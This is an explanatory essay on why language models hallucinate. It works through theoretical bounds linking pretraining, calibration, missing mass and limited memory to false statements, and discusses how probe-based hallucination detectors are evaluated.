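# Are hallucinations built into language model training, and does the lack of an agreed definition make them hard to detect?

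## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek answer a question by continuing it. Their answers are fluent but sometimes include plausible statements that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. The replies were 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

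Other models also got similar questions wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and DeepSeek said the degree was from Harvard instead of Carnegie Mellon. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the same researchers asked newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. They got three unrelated expansions, all wrong.

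The birthday case is the most useful of these because the three dates differ. A model that had picked up one wrong date from a bad web page would probably have repeated it. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have had no date to repeat, and it gave one anyway, against an explicit instruction. This raises two questions. Does the way developers train these models regularly produce such answers? Can anyone build a reliable detector for them while researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination?

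### What pretraining rewards

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The program can repeat these steps to produce an answer of any length.

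Pretraining is the stage that sets the probabilities. Developers take a corpus that may run to trillions of tokens and adjust the model, position by position, so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. They score the model by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, write the loss for whole texts as

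L(p̂) = E [ −Σᵢ log p̂(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a text, p̂ is the probability the model assigns, and E is the average over texts drawn from the training distribution. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the loss per token.

For example, a model might complete the sentence "Lena's birthday is in March" with the following made-up probabilities, treating each word as one token. After "Lena's birthday", it gives "is" a probability of 0.8, then "in" 0.25, then "March" 0.08. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 1.39 and 2.53, and their average is 1.38. If the model had given "March" 0.5, the average would have been 0.77. Training lowers this average, so training on this sentence pushes the probability of "March" up.

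Suppose the training corpus never mentions Lena's birthday. The model has learned from similar sentences that a month comes next, but nothing favours one month over another. If it gives each month a probability of 1/12, its expected loss on that token is 2.48. If it puts 0.9 on one month and divides the rest evenly among the other eleven, the expected loss rises to 4.32, because the confident choice is usually wrong and the loss is large when it is. Training therefore favours the even spread, which also accurately reflects the lack of information. But the reader never sees that spread. The program picks one of the twelve months at random and prints it in a grammatical sentence, which is false eleven times out of twelve.

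"I don't know" would avoid the error, but producing it here would rarely lower the loss, because people who write "Lena's birthday is" nearly always go on to say when it is. If a model moved half of its probability from the months to "I don't know", its loss would rise by 0.69 every time a month followed.

Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, explains that the model sees only examples of fluent text. It can still learn many facts this way. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which next-token prediction can teach that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. What a model learns depends on whether the corpus supplies a pattern or enough repetition. Spelling follows rules, so spelling mistakes fade as models grow.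 A birthday is an arbitrary fact that no pattern implies, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting pet photographs by the pet's birthday, a task at which any algorithm would fail, however advanced.

### What post-training adds

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It will continue a question with an answer because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on hundreds of thousands of questions and requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training raises the probability of the kinds of output they prefer. Other forms of reinforcement learning score outputs automatically, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is right.

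Post-training matters for hallucination because it changes what the model is rewarded for. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, whereas post-training can reward anything developers can score, including abstention (replying "I don't know" instead of answering). In principle, a developer could move the probability that a base model spreads over twelve months to an abstention. Horokh and Rizzo list reducing hallucinations, for instance through expressions of uncertainty, among the important goals of post-training. Developers can also accidentally train a model to guess if their scoring gives credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

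### How a detector reads a model

A reader who sees only "Lena's birthday is in March" cannot tell whether the month is a fact the model learned or a random pick from twelve. The model's computation may well differ between the two cases, and one family of detectors relies on that possibility. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. These vectors are the model's internal states. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can record them.

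A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's internal states. To build one, researchers collect a few thousand answers from the model and label each as hallucinated or sound, usually with human annotators. They record the activation vector h at some layer while the model processes each answer, often at the last token. Then they fit a weight for every entry of the vector. The simplest version, logistic regression, computes a score of 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the fitting pushes it towards 1 for answers labelled hallucinated. Probes of this sort add almost no computation to running the model, but the labels are their only source of information about what a hallucination is.

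The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be calculated without choosing a cut-off, which is convenient but can overstate how useful a detector is in practice. A user who wants warnings has to choose a cut-off, and one that works well for medical questions may work badly for news summaries.

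An AUROC also means little without knowing where the test answers came from. Researchers commonly run an in-distribution test, training the probe on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. The held-out answers are new to the probe, but they share the dataset's topics, prompt format, annotators and quirks. An out-of-distribution test uses answers from a different dataset, task, domain or language. A probe can score very differently on the two tests. For example, if the false answers in a dataset happen to be longer than the true ones, a probe that has learned to measure length will do well on the held-out part but drop to about 0.5 on a second dataset where length and truth are unrelated. Only the out-of-distribution test exposes this mistake, and it is also closer to real use, where nobody controls what people ask.

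### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of hallucination often run together four claims:

- (a) Training produces hallucinations as a regular result, even when the training text contains no errors.
- (b) Hallucinations must therefore persist in finished models.
- (c) Researchers have no agreed formal definition of hallucination.
- (d) The lack of a definition is the reason detectors trained on one dataset fail on another.

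Claim (a) is stronger than the claim that models copy mistakes from the web. Kalai and colleagues assume an error-free corpus and still derive a lower bound on the errors of a base model whose probabilities fit that corpus well. They reject (b), writing that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a simple program that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answers everything else with "I don't know".

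So training can routinely produce false statements even though the finished product makes none. The counterexample shows only this, because a program that declines nearly every request is not a useful assistant. It doesn't show how much usefulness a general model would lose by abstaining in the right places, or whether developers will accept that loss. Hallucinations may persist for years because of how people score models, even if no theorem requires it. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe them as an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives. Refuting (a) would not settle the matter either, because some theorists argue that the limits of computation make hallucination inevitable, whatever the training method.

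Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which proposes a single definition to replace the existing ones, says that the term "now means different things in different contexts". OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, while *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts any claim that the model's training data do not support. These definitions use different references, a reference being whatever a statement is checked against. OpenAI's reference is the world, and the other paper's is the training data. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly, its answer would have been true but unsupported by the training data, so only the second definition would have counted it as a hallucination. When a model repeats a popular myth from its training data,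 the answer is false but supported, so only OpenAI's definition counts it.

The proofs behind (a) can hold despite this disagreement, because Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors without specifying which texts belong in which group. Training a detector does require that decision, because somebody has to label each training example.

A missing definition could therefore cause the failure in (d). One dataset's annotators might mark a summary as hallucinated if it adds anything absent from the source article, while another's might mark only false statements. If a summary adds the correct fact that Paris is the capital of France, it is a hallucination in the first dataset but not in the second. No detector can match both sets of labels, however well it interprets the model.

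But (c) can be true and (d) false. The probe that measures length would fail on a new dataset even if every annotator used the same definition, because it relies on a coincidence in its training examples. Conversely, two groups might define hallucination differently but still label nearly all ordinary answers alike, in which case their disagreement would do detectors little harm. To tell these cases apart, researchers can hold the definition fixed and change the dataset. If detectors still fail, the lack of an agreed definition cannot be the whole explanation.

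*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), a paper from the Samsung AI Research Center in Warsaw, connects (c) and (d). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues advise researchers to begin with a rigorous mathematical definition of hallucination, and add that "in the absence of one, it is challenging to design a detector". They also suspect that detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset, a different explanation that would call for a different remedy.

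## Proofs that fitting a text distribution produces false statements

Lena's birthday showed how a model can invent a fact simply by fitting its corpus well. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Their setting is much simpler than a chatbot's. A model receives n documents drawn independently from a fixed source, then writes its own without a prompt. Each document contains at most one "factoid", which is either a fact or a hallucination, and every factoid in the training documents is a fact. Factoids are arbitrary, like birthdays. A typical one is about who ate what, where, when and why, such as Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday.

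### Calibration and missing mass

Calibration, one of the two quantities the theorem relies on, is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to models that generate text. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the factoids it writes with probability z also have an average probability of z in the source. This requirement is weak, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible factoid, true or false, meets it.

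Missing mass is the probability that the next factoid from the source does not appear in the training documents. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing found that it can be estimated by the share of training documents whose factoid occurs exactly once, a result I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate works because, if one document were removed at random, its factoid would be new to someone who had read all the others only if it occurred once. If three documents out of ten contain a factoid found nowhere else, the estimated missing mass is 30%.

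With at least 99% probability, and under the assumption that every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

In the proof, a calibrated model has to give unseen factoids roughly the same total probability as the source does, which is called the missing mass. A few of these factoids are true and a vast number are false, and the training documents don't show which are which, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of the who-ate-what posts in a corpus appear exactly once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the posts of this type that it writes.

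No general argument could prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate, because Kalai and Vempala describe an almost perfectly calibrated algorithm whose rate is no higher than the estimated missing mass. The algorithm memorises the training facts and spreads a share of probability equal to that estimate evenly over all unseen factoids.

Despite its title, the paper warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. It finds no statistical reason for a pretrained model to err on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, or on systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule the model can learn. It also finds no clear statistical argument for errors that contradict a document supplied to the model, since anyone able to check the output against that document could filter them out.

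The third term also limits where the theorem is useful. It is negligible for posts about who ate what, because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless unless more than 82% of the facts occur once.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues use a different argument for birthdays, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" responses. They show that, roughly, generating only valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from errors. Researchers have studied classification errors for decades, so this result makes it possible to predict which kinds of false statement a model will produce.

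The construction starts by dividing a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p gives all its probability to V. The model p̂ gives some probability to texts in E, and its error rate, err, is the sum of those probabilities.

The proof next uses a test called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to label each item as valid or as an error. Each item has an equal chance of being a text from the training distribution or an error picked uniformly at random from E.

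Any language model can take this test. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The threshold is a natural one, because a generator that picked errors at random would give each of them a probability of exactly 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this rule mislabels. Then for every model,

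err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives to them.

Lena's birth month has one valid answer and eleven errors, so the threshold is 1/11. A model with no information about Lena gives each month a probability of 1/12, which is below the threshold, so the rule labels all twelve months as errors. It is right about the eleven wrong months and wrong about the true one, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/11, or 90.9%, and its actual error rate is 11/12, or 91.7%.

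Miscalibration weakens the guarantee without necessarily making the model more accurate. If the model put probability 0.9 on a single wrong month and divided the rest evenly, δ would be 0.9 and the bound would fall to 10%, but the real error rate would rise to 99%.

The proof of the inequality treats texts above and below the threshold separately.

**Above the threshold**, the rule's only mistakes are errors that it labels valid. The test presents each error with probability 1/(2|E|), which is one half for the coin times 1/|E| for the random pick. The model writes each of these mislabeled errors with probability more than 1/|E|, over twice the probability that the test presents it. The model's total probability of writing an error from this group is therefore at least twice the rule's mistake rate here.

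**Below the threshold**, the rule's only mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. The test presents each valid text with half its training probability, so p(B), the total training probability of the texts below the threshold, is twice the rate of these mistakes. The model gives the same texts a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must fall on errors.

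Adding the two parts gives the bound. The argument is the same with prompts, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

Horokh and Rizzo check that the bound allows for models that never make errors. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly has no miscalibration, and its classifier is nearly perfect. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 if abstentions are rare in the corpus. A model that only recites its training examples gives a total probability of 1 to the texts it has seen, whereas the source gives them 1 minus the missing mass. Its δ therefore equals the missing mass, which cancels the rest of the bound.

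### Why pretraining makes δ small

The bound matters only if real base models have a small δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising cross-entropy makes it small. Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 0.7, while the training distribution gives them 0.6, so that δ is 0.1. Now multiply the model's probability for each of those texts by a common factor, 1 + α, and rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. In Horokh and Rizzo's version of the calculation, the loss becomes

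ℓ(α) = L(p̂) + log(1 + α·p̂(A)) − p(A)·log(1 + α)

where A is the set of texts above the threshold. The slope of this curve at α = 0 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. Whenever δ is not zero, then, some small rescaling would reduce the loss, and the model is not yet at a minimum. In the example the best factor is about 0.64. It brings the model's total for those texts down to 0.6 and cuts the loss by 0.023.

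This is a good argument for a small δ, but it does not establish that δ is zero. It assumes that the model can scale the probability of a whole class of texts up or down by changing one token's probabilities at a time. The benefit of correcting δ also shrinks quickly as δ gets smaller. In the same example, correcting a δ of 0.01 would cut the loss by only about 0.0002, so training that stops early could easily leave a δ of that size. One percentage point hardly matters when the missing mass is 20%, but it would cancel the bound for facts whose missing mass is 1%.

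Measurements on real models mostly support the argument. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open-ended answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one), and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

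Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers had predicted this pattern. Their theory is that training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is harder when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet done.

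These tests make a small δ believable for a base model giving short factual answers, as in the birthday example, but give weaker support for long reasoning. They do not measure δ itself, which concerns a single threshold over all plausible texts.

### Arbitrary facts with numbers

Getting an error rate from the general bound requires knowing err_iiv, which Kalai and colleagues work out for arbitrary facts. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a list and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data sometimes contain the answer to a question and sometimes "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

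Training cannot depend on answers that the training data lack, so one can imagine choosing those answers after training. Suppose the classifier built from the finished model accepts k of the 365 possible birthdays for some unseen person. When the true date is then drawn at random, the classifier has a 1 − k/365 chance of rejecting it, and on average it accepts a share k/365 of the wrong dates. The test weights these two mistakes equally, so the expected error rate is 1/2 whatever k is. No training method can therefore do better than a coin toss on unseen people, and 2·err_iiv is about equal to the missing mass.

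The missing mass can again be estimated by counting. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, a local politician's twice and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, not 2/4, because N counts examples rather than people.

For birthdays, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

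err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term is the ratio of valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") to wrong ones, and comes to 0.005. The third allows for chance in the sampling of the training data, and its size depends heavily on N. With a singleton rate of 20%, the results are:

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
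|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The bound first rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. A model trained on 10,000 examples would still have to guess about people missing from its training data, but at that size the proof's safety margins are too wide to guarantee an error rate above zero. At the scale of pretraining, the margins hardly matter.

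The theorem also gives an upper bound on the minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting is therefore very close to the singleton rate.

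The same algorithm shows why adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not stop a model from inventing facts. If people in the corpus decline to give a birthday half the time, a calibrated model does too. But the corpus does not show which questions this particular model is unable to answer, so when asked about someone it has never read about, the model abstains in half of its replies and invents a date in nearly all the others. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the conjecture that an error-free corpus with many abstentions would eliminate most hallucinations.

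The singleton rate for the capitals of countries is about zero, so the theorem gives no lower bound. This fits the observation that models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Errors from a poor model

Missing information cannot explain every false statement. References to books and articles tend to appear many times in a large corpus, on personal pages, in catalogues and in other works, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores titles, since a database filled from the same training data would be more reliable.

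The Is-It-Valid bound also applies when no model of a given type can separate valid texts from errors, because err_iiv is then large for all models of that type, however much data they receive. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, are an example. They predict each word from the two words before it. For the sentence openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both openings end with "out of", so a trigram model has to treat them identically. The bound for two-way choices like this one has no δ term, and it gives an error rate of at least 1/2.

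Such errors are usually not hallucinations, because they are too implausible to mislead anyone. Kalai and Vempala observe that trigram models were well calibrated token by token, but hallucination was not a major problem because most of their output was gibberish.

In a more modern case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The question contains all the information needed to reach the right answer, 1, but the model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, spells the word out and counts reliably. A better model therefore fixed this error, but even a better model could not recover a birthday that is missing from its data.

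### Innovation

A recitation model avoids false statements by never writing anything new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is essentially the only way to avoid them within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data, and the innovation rate as the total probability of those statements.

A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data are all true and any false statement must come from outside them. The converse holds with high probability because, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and true statements are rare. If the world can contain at most K facts and there are |U| unseen statements, an innovating model hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

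The hallucination rate is also close to the innovation rate. With probability at least 1 − ε, it is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − K/(ε|U|). If there are a million unseen statements for every fact, then with 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the probability that the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. Das and Srivastava summarise the argument for a second bound as "scatter or spike". If a model scatters its probability over many unseen statements, most of that probability falls on false ones because few are true, and if it concentrates on one, that statement is almost certainly false for the same reason.

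Neither bound depends on the size of the corpus. One version of Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem had an error term that grew with n, so without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, it left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would remove hallucination. Das and Srivastava conclude, without that assumption, that more data cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that continues to innovate. More data can still reduce it, because a calibrated model innovates less as the missing mass shrinks.

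Without the assumption, converting the result back into missing mass gives a bound that is weaker by a factor of K + 1. For a missing mass of 20% and only a thousand facts, it guarantees a hallucination rate of about 0.02%, which is too low to be of practical use. The innovation rate is more useful, and a developer who has the training data can measure it by checking how many generated statements are not in that data.

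Their experiments give limited support. When they trained n-gram models (which predict the next word from a few preceding words) on made-up biographical records, the innovation and hallucination rates were identical, as they acknowledge one might have expected. When they trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews, the two rates moved closely together. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true.

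The theory is also limited by its definition of truth, which counts any statement the source could produce as a fact. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something Wikipedia would not contain. A model that correctly adds two numbers nobody has added in print innovates without saying anything false, but the theorem excludes this case by assuming that the training data reveal nothing about unseen statements. Das and Srivastava interpret their result as describing innovation without feedback on meaning, and they allow that such feedback could reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

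### What the argument depends on

Kalai and colleagues say their analysis applies to any method of fitting a distribution over texts, and their proof supports this. It uses only the total probability of each text, and any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. A system that produced all its words at once would therefore face the same bound if it matched the corpus equally well. Many people instead blame hallucination on next-word prediction. They argue that a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to supply a date. Generating one word at a time may cause errors beyond those the bound implies, because it limits how much a model can compute before it commits to a word.

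The argument does depend on the aim of matching the corpus, which is why Kalai and colleagues confine inevitability to base models. The bound also implies that a model which makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper, writing that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means fidelity to the corpus, so a finished assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than people do online has a large δ, even though it may judge its own chances of being right very accurately. Post-training can move a model towards this behaviour, provided its scoring does not favour guessing.

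Even for base models, the theorem makes errors inevitable only where δ is smaller than the missing mass, and only on the type of fact it describes. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how well the theorem's assumptions fit real data.

Assuming that the training data are true makes the bound conservative. Real corpora contain mistakes and myths, and a model that fits them will reproduce some of these on top of the errors the theorem predicts. The assumption also makes the result less sensitive to how hallucination is defined. An entirely true corpus supports no false statements, so the bound holds whether a hallucination is a false statement or one that the training data do not support.

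The proof uses the uniformly random errors in the Is-It-Valid test only to measure difficulty, so they don't show which mistakes a model makes. They probably also make the bound conservative. Random errors are often easy to spot, so a classifier will tend to have a lower error rate (err_iiv) on this test than on one that uses plausible falsehoods, and a lower err_iiv gives a lower bound. For birthdays, random errors don't weaken the bound, because one wrong date is as plausible as another.

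The theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern. If unseen facts are partly predictable, a model can guess them correctly more often than chance, and its error rate can fall below the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day, whose meals a model could learn to predict. They also concede that documents containing several related facts might make hallucination less likely than in their idealised setting. The theorem is therefore more reliable for facts like birthdays than for facts that a well-informed person could guess.

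The theorem assumes that users' questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when this assumption fails, but the error rate could move either way depending on what people ask. If users mostly ask about Einstein, fewer of their questions will fall into gaps in the model's knowledge than its singleton rate suggests, but many more will if they ask about their own relatives.

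## Proofs from limited memory, uncomputable questions and varied output

The singleton-rate bound attributes hallucination to facts that a model has never seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a model with limited memory makes confident mistakes even when it only has to recognise the facts in its training data and can answer "I don't know" to everything else. Other theorists derive hallucination from the limits of computation, or from the requirement that a model be able to produce everything a language allows.

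### Recognising facts with limited memory

Guo and Li start with a large set of u plausible claims, called the universe. They pick n of these claims at random to be the facts, so that no pattern connects them. A model trains on correctly labelled facts and non-facts. It then receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the claim is one of the n facts. Computer scientists call this task membership testing. Every claim outside the n facts counts as false, even if it is true in reality, so the model has already seen every fact it needs to recognise.

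The model's memory budget is the number of bits of information that its weights hold about which claims are facts. Let μ_K be the distribution of the scores it gives to facts, and μ_N the distribution of the scores it gives to non-facts. When facts are a tiny share of the universe, the model needs about

n · KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

of memory. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of possible scores x is

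KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σₓ μ_K(x) · log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

The divergence is large when facts get scores that non-facts rarely get. It is zero when facts and non-facts get the same scores equally often. The model then needs no memory, but its scores don't help tell facts from non-facts. Guo and Li set limits on the average error for facts and for non-facts, and look for the pair of score distributions that meets both limits with the smallest divergence. They prove that no method can meet these limits with less memory than this minimum, and that some methods come arbitrarily close to it.

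The simplest case is a filter, a data structure that returns only "yes" or "no", such as the well-known Bloom filter from 1970. Suppose a filter returns "yes" for every fact and for a fraction ε of non-facts. The probability of "yes" is then 1 for facts and ε for non-facts, so the divergence is log₂(1/ε). The filter needs 6.6 bits of memory per fact if it accepts 1% of non-facts, and 13.3 bits if it accepts 0.01%.

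Counting gives the same answer. Without any memory, each fact could be any of the u claims. The filter narrows this to the roughly εu claims it accepts, and cutting the possibilities by a factor of 1/ε takes log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Halving the error rate therefore takes one more bit per fact. Removing all errors requires a complete list of the facts, which takes about log₂(u/n) + 1.4 bits per fact. For a million facts among a trillion claims, that is 21.4 bits, and the figure grows without limit as the number of claims grows.

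Such error rates can lead a model to invent answers even when it is free to abstain, because it lacks the memory to tell when it should. Suppose a model is asked for Lena's birthday but has never read about her. It checks all 365 dates, replies with one that its filter accepts, and says "I don't know" if the filter rejects them all. If the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each date, at least one date passes 97% of the time, and the model invents a birthday. At 0.01%, this happens 3.6% of the time.

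A more cautious model could also reject some of the facts it has learned. If it rejects a share r of them, the cost per fact becomes

(1 − r) · log₂((1 − r)/ε) + r · log₂(r/(1 − ε))

With the memory fixed at 6.6 bits per fact, the best achievable error rates are:

| Known facts rejected | Non-facts accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |

Caution can therefore greatly reduce hallucination, but it also makes the model refuse questions it could have answered. Guo and Li's bound covers every rule that ends in a yes or no, including a cut-off on a confidence score and a chain of verification steps. If the universe is unlimited, any filter that never accepts a non-fact must reject everything.

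### Why the best errors are confident ones

A model that returns scores between 0 and 1 could also express doubt when short of memory by giving uncertain claims a score of 0.2 or 0.4, and a cautious user could then ignore them. Guo and Li prove that this wastes memory if error is measured by log loss, which is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact.

The unique best solution gives every fact the same score, x\*. A fraction q of the non-facts also gets x\*, and the rest get 0. This solution uses log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so the memory limit alone determines q. No score cut-off can remove these hallucinations without removing every fact too.

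This is because a model saves memory only by failing to distinguish facts from non-facts. Suppose it gives a non-fact a score of 0.2, and no fact has that score. The model has already used the memory needed to tell this claim from the facts, so it could lower the claim's score to 0 and reduce its loss without using more memory. It also can't forget a fact completely, because a fact with a score of 0 has an infinite log loss.

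The shared score depends on the training mix. With 2 bits per fact, q is 1/4. If training gives facts and non-facts equal weight, the value of x\* that minimises the total loss is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. This estimate is accurate for that mix because four out of five claims with this score are facts. If facts had a hundredth of the weight of non-facts, x\* would be about 0.04. Limited memory explains why the model can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts, but its high confidence in them also depends on how often facts appear in training. Guo and Li therefore suggest that developers put more emphasis on rejecting non-facts.

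### Tests on random strings and book numbers

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as the facts. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts.

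After 30,000 passes through the facts, the models scored many non-facts near 0 but scored others as high as the facts. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. The results matched the theory less closely when training put little weight on facts, because the scores of both facts and non-facts spread out instead of clustering at the predicted points.

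The theory also fitted less well when facts were common. With equal weights, the excess over the minimum was 12% when facts made up 0.3% or 3% of the universe, but 40% when they made up 30%.

Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In some runs the facts were 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and in others 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs were hard to spot because each began with four digits from a real one and ended with a correct check digit.

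All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. The model learned faster than one trained from scratch, but its earlier training did not noticeably reduce the memory it needed, even for ISBNs. In one typical run, the divergence was 3.44 bits per ISBN. A perfectly efficient yes-or-no filter with that much memory would still accept 9% of false ISBNs.

These experiments test only recognition, because the models scored claims that the researchers gave them and did not write their own answers. The ISBN test also depends on the closed-world definition. Guo and Li removed only the 10,000 training numbers from the false set, so some "false" ISBNs may belong to real books.

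### How much memory a large model has for facts

The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with two billion parameters could hold 300 million facts while accepting only 0.01% of non-facts. So the theorem predicts frequent hallucination in large models only if most of their capacity can't be used to store arbitrary facts.

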